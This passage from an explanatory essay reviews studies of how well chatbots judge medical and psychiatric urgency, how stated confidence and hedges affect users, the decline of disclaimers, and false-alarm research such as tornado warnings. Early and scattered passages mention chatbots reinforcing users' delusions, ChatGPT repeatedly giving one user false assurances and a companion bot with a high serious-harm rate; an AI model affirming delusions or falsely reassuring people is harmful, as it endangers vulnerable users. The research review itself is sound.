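The wording has to express doubt about the premise itself. "Nothing you've told me suggests that anyone is watching you" gives a frightened man a reason to doubt his suspicion, whereas the hedge "They may be watching you" makes it sound reasonable. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed uncertainty about the wrong thing when Lee suggested, with no earlier conversation, that he and the chatbot were the only conscious minds. It replied that whether it had an inner life was "genuinely uncertain". Lee most needed to hear that other people are conscious, which required no hedge, though the reply may be a fair answer to a philosophical question.

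Early doubt from the chatbot would probably have helped Brooks more than Gavalas. Brooks kept asking for the truth, and ChatGPT could have answered as Gemini later did. If the lawsuit is right, Gavalas believed he was taking orders in a secret war. Characters in spy stories are often unsure whether the truck will come, so he could easily have taken a hedge as part of the plot. Before a hedge could help, Gemini would have had to tell him plainly that there was no war.

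## How well chatbots judge urgency and know when they are wrong

All four views depend, to different degrees, on chatbots being able to tell a likely emergency from an unlikely one. A rule that sends everyone with a possibly deadly symptom to hospital works as long as the chatbot notices the symptom. If drastic advice requires stronger evidence, the chatbot must be able to tell a 1% danger from a 20% danger, and under Jeffrey's approach it must also state those figures accurately. A chatbot can break off delusional conversations only if it can recognize a delusion. The worse chatbots are at these judgments, the better a simple referral rule looks, because the finer rules would depend on unreliable estimates.

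### What the ChatGPT Health test found

Most of the evidence is medical, and the best-known test is of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team led from Mount Sinai's medical school in New York started the testing reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as lab results. They ran each of the 60 case descriptions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether other people played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care, for a total of 960 responses.

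The prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). Three physicians had independently used published guidelines to decide the right level for each vignette, and they agreed closely. Half of the vignettes had a single right answer, and the table covers only those. The other half were borderline, and the physicians accepted two neighboring levels for each.

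| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The tool did worst at the two extremes. When patients only needed to rest at home, it told them to see a doctor in 95% of the responses without measurements and 34% of those with them. The higher figure is probably closer to everyday use, because few people at home have lab results to type in. Healthcare Brew (2026) notes that the tool never sent patients who only needed rest to the emergency room. It did send people there in 22% of the responses where seeing a doctor within 48 hours would have been soon enough.

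The study is also known for an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of family or friends playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the share of responses that differed from ChatGPT Health's usual answer from 3.3% to 13.3%. The odds ratio is larger than those percentages suggest because it adjusts for differences between vignettes. It also counts shifts in both directions, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care. Among the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common when somebody played down the symptoms (15 of 112 responses, against 20 of 112). The study is therefore weak evidence that a dismissive relative can make the tool miss an emergency.

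The researchers also checked a banner that links to the 988 crisis line. They wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient who had thought about a method of suicide, it appeared in all 16 responses when no lab results were given and in none of the 16 when normal results were included, although normal blood tests don't indicate whether someone will attempt suicide.

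Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the evidence for this is limited. The alert banner appeared in 17% of responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 24% of responses to those with active thoughts but no method, and 6% of responses to a patient with only passive thoughts. All the banners in the first group came from one scenario, and all those in the second came from another. The banner was certainly erratic, which is a problem even if the alerts were not inverted.

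### Four vignettes behind the 52%

The news reported that 52% of emergencies were under-triaged, a figure based on 33 of 64 responses to only four vignettes. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. Of the 33 under-triaged responses, 28 were to the asthma vignettes. Changing the patient's race or gender made little difference to the answers, so the 64 responses are far from 64 separate tests. A peer reviewer raised the same objection with Ramaswamy and colleagues, writing that the model wasn't "truly being stress tested 960 times".

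The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses. With these included, it under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Without them, the rate was 33 of 64, or 52%. Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to include, so neither is the chance that ChatGPT Health will miss a user's emergency.

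In one test case, an asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's carbon dioxide level was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing. ChatGPT Health identified this but reassured the patient because they could still speak in full sentences. Nadkarni said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the tool had trouble with cases involving an "element of time". It could recognize an emergency that was already under way but sometimes missed one that was still developing.

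### OpenAI's reply and the effect of the answer format

OpenAI objected that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". A spokesperson told Medical Economics that patients are meant to answer follow-up questions over several messages, and that the company was still improving the tool before a wider release. This is a fair complaint about the prompt, which required ChatGPT Health to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. But it doesn't show that a conversation would have led to better advice.

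*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format of the test affected the results. The researchers work in Australia, where ChatGPT Health wasn't available, so they gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

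| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Acceptable answers on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with an explanation | 17% | 82% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 81% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% | 79% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter only | 21% | 84% |

The 17% is not comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52%, because the six models were tested only on the basic version of each vignette. ChatGPT Health missed one of those four basic versions.

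Free text made the results look worse here but much better in an earlier experiment. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models on an asthma case of their own. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

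The format can push results either way because the four-letter scale has no option for "today". C allows a wait of up to two days, and D means leaving now. If a model would advise an asthma patient to see a doctor within a few hours, it has to choose C or D, and models choose differently from case to case. In free text, a model can write "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high", but someone then has to assign that advice a letter.

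In the replication, two AI models scored the free-text answers, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions. They gave a C to every free-text answer counted as a "miss" on the four emergency vignettes, but many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day. A patient who followed that advice would have reached a doctor much sooner than a C implies.

About 60% of all free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient could check or report, such as a glucose reading. The test ended before the patient could reply.

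Doctors also disagree about the asthma patient. The original physicians labeled the case an emergency based on asthma guidelines. A physician who audited the replication didn't think the emergency room was the only defensible advice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. This is one doctor's opinion, but it greatly affects how to interpret a percentage based mostly on asthma responses.

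The replication doesn't rule out that some models actually gave weaker advice in free text, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected new answers for each format instead of rescoring the same ones. In every format, the models did badly on the asthma vignette that lacked measurements.

These objections don't explain at least one failure in the original study. In 5 of 16 responses to lab results that met the criteria for diabetic ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The six other models sent the same patient to the emergency department in all 42 runs, whatever the format, so the prompt alone can't explain the error. A weaker model might explain it, since the original team logged GPT-5 mini, a small model, as the one behind ChatGPT Health at the time. The replication didn't test the crisis banner, so it gives no reason to dismiss the finding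 that the banner appeared erratically.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms in newer models

The product has changed since January. OpenAI says its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, now performs about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). ChatGPT Health opened to adults across the United States in July (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*). Nobody appears to have repeated the January test on the version the public now uses.

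The closest substitute is *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), which tested 11 models on 269 messages based on real medical exchanges. Each message contained only what the patient had disclosed so far, and the right response was one of four: asking for more information, suggesting care at home, recommending a routine appointment or recommending urgent care. The table shows results for four of the models when given a short instruction to be brief, safe and practical. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how many times more likely each model was to recommend urgent care when the patient needed it than when the patient didn't.

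| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases called urgent | Times likelier when urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 17% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 8% | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 8% | 9 |
| Gemini Pro | 37% | 6% | 11 |

The last column shows how much an urgent recommendation should change a user's estimate of the danger. If the base rate is 0.1%, an urgent recommendation from Claude Opus 4.7 raises the chance of a real emergency to about 1%. That is roughly the action threshold in the earlier example of a woman deciding whether to go to hospital. The same recommendation would be far too weak for the man with the hammer, who needed evidence about 250 times as likely to appear if the killers were real as if they were not. GPT-5.5 misses fewer emergencies, but it calls so many non-emergencies urgent that its recommendation raises the chance to only about 0.5%.

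These figures are rough. Only 51 of the messages called for urgent care, so GPT-5.5's 10% is five misses. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases and classified every model's answers, although two human reviewers who checked a sample mostly agreed with its classifications. Every message described a medical problem, so urgent and non-urgent cases are harder to tell apart than they would be in everyday conversations.

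OpenAI's defense of ChatGPT Health depends on chatbots asking the right questions, but they often don't. In 74 of the messages, the patient had not said enough for anyone to choose a level of care. The models asked a question before giving advice in only 19% of their responses to these messages, and in 34% after the short instruction. Most of the other responses recommended a level of care too early.

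Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT told the user to sit down, listed more than a dozen symptoms that would justify calling 911, went through the common harmless causes and finally asked whether the room was spinning. This is all medically reasonable, but a dizzy person may well stop reading before the question, and ChatGPT needed the answer to determine which part of the list mattered.

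### Psychiatric emergencies and where chatbots draw the line

A chatbot can misjudge urgency because it ranks cases wrongly, or because it ranks them correctly but sets the threshold for emergency care in the wrong place. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these problems. They tested models from eight companies on 112 vignettes, 28 of which were emergencies. The models missed the emergency in 23 of 415 responses to those 28 vignettes (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In these responses, the models often recognized how badly the person had deteriorated but did not recommend emergency care because there was no active suicidal intent or violence.

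The miss rate is close to the 5% that the American College of Surgeons accepts for trauma patients, but the models achieved it by leaning toward urgency. Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. When a patient needed an assessment within a week, the models were right 20% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the four urgency levels at random. The models that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overstate urgency the most.

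The models mostly agreed on which cases were more urgent but set different thresholds between urgency levels. When the researchers adjusted each model's thresholds to fit its past answers, accuracy improved without more missed emergencies. This should encourage people who want chatbot advice to follow explicit thresholds, because a company can adjust a threshold far more easily than it can teach a model to recognize a disease. But the researchers tested the new thresholds on reworded messages about the same patients, which is easier than testing them on different patients.

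Newer models were not reliably better. In four comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same family, the share of emergencies recognized changed by between −4 and +7 percentage points. The test was also easier for all the models than a real crisis, in which someone may type only ten words, because each test message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words.

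Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a result for OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, all of them described without measurements. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates between 2% and 17%. The studies define a miss differently, so these figures can't be used to rank the tools, but 52% looks unusual next to them.

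A chatbot can recognize an emergency and still reply unsafely. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that Grok recognized the crisis in 85% of simulated conversations but had a serious harm rate of 82.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, the safest system tested, was 10%. Tests that only measure how a chatbot rates urgency would not detect this problem.

### How researchers measure confidence

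Researchers can find out how confident a model is by asking it for a percentage or a word such as "high". They can also repeat the question and count how often the answers agree, or use a model that gives a probability for every possible answer.

Researchers can grade the resulting probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for a real danger and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. If a chatbot says 90% and the danger is real, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If there is no danger, it is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A chatbot that always says 50% scores 0.25.

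A chatbot gets a better Brier score by telling cases apart as well as by being well calibrated. Of the two perfectly calibrated chatbots in the earlier example, the one that told everyone 5% scores 0.0475, and the one that told some people 41% and the rest 1% scores 0.0331, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors.

### Confidence that does not reveal mistakes

Ramaswamy and colleagues prompted ChatGPT Health to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Its confidence averaged 79.3% when the answer was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. Even this small gap seems to come from some vignettes being easier than others, because confidence didn't predict which responses to the same vignette were correct.

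The figures seem to cover all 960 responses, of which about 81% were acceptable. If so, ChatGPT Health was right about as often as its average confidence suggested, so it would look well calibrated overall. But its confidence would give a patient almost no help in spotting a bad answer. The overall match also hides its accuracy in emergencies, which was only 48%.

A chatbot judging urgency needs to report the chance of an emergency rather than how sure it is of its recommendation. Suppose it is 76% sure that a patient should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The other 24% covers everything from staying at home to going to the emergency room now. If emergency care accounts for only a tenth of that 24%, the patient has a 2.4% chance of needing it. That may be reason enough to go when a missed emergency could be fatal, even though the chatbot's recommendation is probably right.

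Verbal confidence ratings did no better. In the psychiatric test, 95.6% of the models' ratings were "high", including all 23 for missed emergencies. Nearly half of all the answers were wrong, so at least 44% of those rated "high" must have been wrong, even if every answer with a lower rating was wrong too. Most of these errors were a single level too urgent, and the models were not told what percentage "high" meant. Even so, a rating that is almost always "high" does not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

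Repeating the question wouldn't have exposed the mistakes either. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent the same messages again, the models gave nearly the same answers. Inconsistent answers can reveal that a model is guessing, but these models made the same mistake each time. Allan Brooks had the same problem with ChatGPT, which repeatedly gave him false assurances.

Probabilities for every answer look more promising. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that give a probability for each level of care instead of writing a reply, using 233 invented cases and 10,000 real ones. Given a patient's age, main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model had an AUROC of 0.87. This means that it would give a random emergency a higher probability than a random other case 87% of the time.

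Such a model can also withhold a decision when its estimate is too uncertain. With a 5% margin of error, it could decide whether about half of the users had an emergency, and the rest would have to answer more questions. Bontrup concludes that these models could shorten a symptom assessment but should not replace current triage systems. The result suggests that a chatbot could ask the questions and explain the answer while a separate program estimates the probability. The models are weaker at choosing an exact level of care, and the best ones got only 72% of the invented cases right.

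Some of this overconfidence probably isn't specific to medicine, since models also tend to answer very hard general questions when it would be better not to answer. A health chatbot that behaves this way will give advice when it should ask a question, as most of the models in *CARE-Bench* did.

### Rare emergencies

A model that is well calibrated in a test can be badly overconfident in ordinary use, because emergencies are far more common in tests. In the psychiatric test, a quarter of the vignettes were emergencies. Suppose half of the vignettes with a certain set of symptoms were emergencies, so a well-calibrated model would estimate a 50% chance of an emergency. The symptoms raise the odds from 1:3 to 1:1, which means they are three times as common in emergencies as in other cases. Where only one person in 1,000 has an emergency, the same symptoms raise the chance to just 0.3%. A model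 that still estimates 50% overstates the risk by a factor of more than 160.

To avoid this, the model needs information about who is writing, because reading the symptoms more carefully isn't enough. The probability of an emergency can be very different when a message is sent to a hospital's triage service than when the same message is sent to a general chatbot. A company could estimate the difference by following up a sample of users.

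Average scores also do little to expose errors about rare dangers. Suppose one person in 1,000 has an emergency. A chatbot that tells everyone their risk is 0% has a Brier score of 0.001000, while one that correctly tells everyone 0.1% scores 0.000999. Almost no test could distinguish the two scores. But if people should act when their risk is above 0.05%, as in the earlier example of ringing a helpline, everyone given the 0.1% estimate should ring and nobody given the 0% estimate should. Testers therefore need to report missed emergencies separately and include enough emergencies to measure how often they are missed. The ChatGPT Health study had four emergency vignettes in its main test.

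### Long conversations

The triage tests use only one message, whereas Scott Winters exchanged several hundred with ChatGPT, according to his lawsuit. Even *CARE-Bench*, in which patients disclose more in stages, combines at most three disclosures into a single message and leaves out the chatbot's earlier replies, so it can't measure whether a mistaken diagnosis affects the chatbot's later answers. These tests therefore can't show whether a chatbot's confidence stays accurate over weeks of conversation.

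Studies of delusional conversations disagree about whether a longer conversation history makes newer models safer, and those results don't concern the probabilities that chatbots state.

A simple, direct test would be to put the same symptom at the end of a short conversation and a long one, with nothing medically relevant in the extra messages, and ask the chatbot for the probability of an emergency each time. The two answers should match. If the chatbot gives a lower probability in the long conversation because it has been calling the symptoms harmless, it is treating its own opinion as evidence.

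### Why medical results do not carry over to threats

A chatbot that recognizes a heart attack may still be bad at judging whether somebody is watching a user's house. Doctors can say how urgent a chest pain is because they have examined many people with similar pains and learned what caused them. Nobody has comparable records for people who report that a gray car has been outside for three nights. The police may drive past, see nothing and close the case without learning who was in the car. A tester would then have no correct answer to check the chatbot's judgment against, and no base rate for similar cases.

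There may be no set of threat claims comparable to the medical vignettes. The psychiatric test comes closest, because some of its patients have delusions, but it measures how well chatbots judge how soon a person needs care. A chatbot can judge that correctly and still be wrong about the threat, since a man with a psychotic illness may also have a stalker, and a healthy man may mistake a neighbor's visitor for one.

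The models' lean toward urgency could also have a different effect outside medicine. When a chatbot overrates a medical symptom, the user usually sees a doctor sooner than necessary, and the doctor can correct the mistake. If a man fears assassins and the chatbot is equally cautious about that threat, it may tell him to take the danger seriously, and he may pick up a weapon. If it is cautious about his mental state instead, it may urge him to phone a relative or a crisis line. The medical results don't show which response a chatbot would give, so they can't be used to predict even the direction of its errors.

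Some dangers outside medicine would be easier to test. Tsunami and wildfire warnings have recorded times, so researchers could replay an old emergency minute by minute and check a chatbot's answers at each point. Fire crews measure carbon monoxide when they answer a call. Researchers could pair each caller's description with the reading and score a chatbot's probabilities against it, though the sample would include only people worried enough to call.

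Chatbots' judgment of private threats is harder to test. Court records could supply stalking cases in which the threat was real, but researchers would struggle to find enough cases in which it definitely wasn't, because police seeing nobody outside doesn't prove that nobody was there.

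## How hedges and false alarms affect what people do

Careful wording helps only if it changes what somebody does. Some people want a chatbot to give the same probability regardless of the stakes, which assumes that users will act differently on "about 5%" than on "about 30%". Others want it to send everyone who may be dying to emergency help, which assumes that users will still go after nine false alarms. Vignette tests can't test either assumption, because no human user reads the answers.

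### What members of the public did with a chatbot's help

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested chatbots with human users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what the cause might be and what the patient should do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

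When the researchers gave the chatbots the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

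Some of the loss happened before the chatbot answered. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean told OPB. Two participants described the same life-threatening headache. One called it "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told that person to go to the emergency room. The other left the phrase out and was told to take aspirin and stay at home. More was lost after the chatbots answered, because they mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but often alongside wrong ones, and many users then left the relevant one out of their own answer.

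The participants were not ill, so they had to describe symptoms they had only read about. A person with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too sick to type much. The chatbots also date from 2024. Still, the trial is a warning to health services. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* quotes a strategy paper from Britain's NHS that describes AI as a possible "new gateway to the healthcare system".

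Even if users described their symptoms better, a chatbot's advice might not improve their decisions. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany a real patient's description of symptoms and asked whether it called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. Without conversing with either tool, participants then saw advice from ChatGPT or from Ada, a symptom-checking app, based on the whole description, and chose again. The share of right decisions went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT's advice and from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's.

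Omitted symptoms can't explain why the ChatGPT group failed to improve, because nobody in this trial could have left one out. The format of the advice may matter, since some of the 24 people the researchers interviewed separately found too much information overwhelming. But Ada's advice may simply have been better than ChatGPT's, since Kopka and colleagues chose Ada because it had done well in earlier tests.

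Advice also has to reach the people who need it. According to *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, people without medical training miss a considerable share of emergencies and make most of their triage errors when they feel certain. The Japanese man with the blocked artery thought at first that he had a dental problem, and if he had been sure of it, he might never have asked a chatbot.

### Hedges and the choices people make

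In an early experiment on hedging, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some of them, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

People who saw no hedges gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for people who saw first-person hedges. The share of right answers was 63.9% without hedges and 72.8% with first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had smaller effects that could have been chance. People who worked without the AI got 74.2% right, so first-person hedges prevented most of the loss in accuracy caused by using an unreliable AI.

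Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group did about equally well on hedged answers (75.7% right) and unhedged ones (73.6%), so the hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. People did more of their own searching on hedged answers, which is useful when there is time to search. They also became less willing to use the system at all, and people who stop using a chatbot will miss any warning it could have given them about an emergency such as a heart attack.

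A chatbot's choice of phrase can greatly affect whether people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how the opening words of an AI's answer to a trivia question affected how often people would rely on it.

| Start of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
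| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The figures for "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 52% and 84%, although most speakers would use the two phrases interchangeably. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large to dismiss.

People can sensibly ignore a quiz answer that begins "I'm not sure, maybe it's". But "I'm not sure, maybe it's carbon monoxide" fairly describes a 2% chance of carbon monoxide in the house, and if the couple with headaches ignored it too, they would stay in bed and could die.

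Hedges would be more useful if they appeared when the model was likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people and three models that are now old. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They rated a right answer above a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

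Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. This is a problem for frightened users, because chatbots tend to answer health questions at length.

When the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were noticeably better, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39%.

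A well-placed hedge might do more good in an emergency than it did in this experiment, provided that the chatbot also tells the user whom to phone. Someone who doubts the answer to a physics question that she can't solve has no way to get a better one, but someone with a headache can phone a nurse.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers. Three groups saw the AI's uncertainty, shown as a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram scoring each step of the reasoning, or red shading on doubtful words. A fourth group saw no uncertainty display. None of the displays reliably changed how many questions people got right.

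Shading the doubtful words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, the opposite of what a designer would want. The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it did fewer web searches and opened a link on an estimated 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants felt able to judge the answer from the diagram alone. A display like this would be worse than none if it stopped the woman with the headache from looking at her carbon monoxide detector.

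### Changes in trust that may not change actions

Many experiments measure only what people think of an answer, but a warning can lower a person's trust without changing what they do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice, and notes that chat logs don't record most of users' later decisions.

The largest of these experiments, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high. Participants shown a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 among those shown a low-confidence indicator. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the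 same small amount. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

One experiment found a swing from 4% to 96%, while another found a difference of 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The tasks probably explain much of this gap. The trivia players had to choose whether to rely on an answer and had little to go on except the phrase. Warren and colleagues asked people to rate full answers, some of which showed the confidence in a small label underneath. The people they interviewed also disagreed about what confidence meant. One participant took "very confident" to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, so she didn't have to.

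Longer warnings about chatbots' risks lower trust more than short ones. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed some of their 500 participants cards that each described one risk and gave an example of a bad health answer. Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 in these groups and 3.13 in the group that saw only the usual one-line notice. But overall, the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. People who knew more about AI gained some confidence from the cards, while those who dislike analytical thinking lost some.

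The cards also made people more inclined to use ordinary web searches for medical questions, but participants still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship. That exception is worrying because Adam Hourican, who was lonely, began talking to Ani for company. Zhou and colleagues asked only about attitudes, so it is unclear whether seeing the cards would change anyone's later behavior.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found that lay readers rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers and said they would be inclined to follow the AI answers, even when this meant seeking care they didn't need. People's reports of what they actually did suggest more restraint. In a survey reported in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), 30 of 63 people who had used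 chatbots for health information said they had followed the advice, and 12 said they had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. The figures are rough because the sample is small, but acting on a chatbot's advice without checking it was clearly not rare.

### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Chatbots tell people that they are not doctors much less often than they used to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. Across all years, only 4.8% of answers to emergency questions included one.

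The decline in disclaimers is real, but it is weak evidence about whether the advice got worse. The researchers counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and left out suggestions to consult a doctor, which matter far more in an emergency. A man with chest pain already knows that a chatbot is not a doctor, and a disclaimer doesn't help him decide what to do. The 2022 figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers used programming interfaces, so they would not have seen notices that the apps display around an answer.

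Nobody appears to have repeated the count on the models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether disclaimers within answers are still as rare. The apps themselves do carry a warning, and Zhou and colleagues describe "AI can make mistakes" as the standard notice in products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

A notice that never changes appears under a pancake recipe and under advice about a blood clot, whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't help users decide which answers to doubt. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimers is a better idea than putting them in every answer, since users will probably learn to skip a paragraph they see every time.

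### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false official warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to seek shelter immediately and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". A worker at the state's emergency management agency had sent the alert during an exercise, and the correction took 38 minutes to reach phones.

The alert came from the government and had no hedge, but many people did not simply take cover. In a survey by DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), people who lived through it described looking for confirmation, contacting their families and being confused about how to protect themselves. In a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Murthy and colleagues (2019) compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes of the alert with 8,650 from the next 38 minutes. During the alert, people shared the warning and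 tried to find out whether it was genuine. Afterwards, they expressed distrust of the authorities and complained that they hadn't known what to do.

Checking helped, because the agency announced on Twitter at about 8:20 that there was no threat, some 25 minutes before the correction arrived by phone. Hourican had no comparable source, because no agency would have issued a statement about assassins on his street.

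The surveys and tweets don't show whether people in Hawaii would respond less to the next alert. Researchers need to look at places with repeated false alarms to find that out.

### Whether repeated false alarms weaken the response

Tornado warnings are the best source of evidence on how false alarms affect what people do, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested whether American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 caused more casualties where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, after accounting for other influences on casualties.

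Simmons and Sutter found that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings, roughly the typical difference between an area and the average, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They also found that earlier warnings had a benefit of about the same size, so a forecaster who issues more warnings to avoid missing a tornado may gain nothing overall.

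These records of deaths and injuries are more persuasive than a questionnaire, but they don't show whether anyone heard a siren and decided to ignore it. Areas with many false alarms could differ in some other, unmeasured way.

Surveys that asked people about their behavior have produced conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false didn't match the actual ratios, so it is hard to see how the ratios could have influenced them. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between the actual ratio and protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were somewhat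 more likely to take shelter.

Hurricane evacuations are another contrary case. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied South Carolina residents who had faced two evacuation orders in one summer for storms that largely missed them. The first false alarm had little influence on who left the second time.

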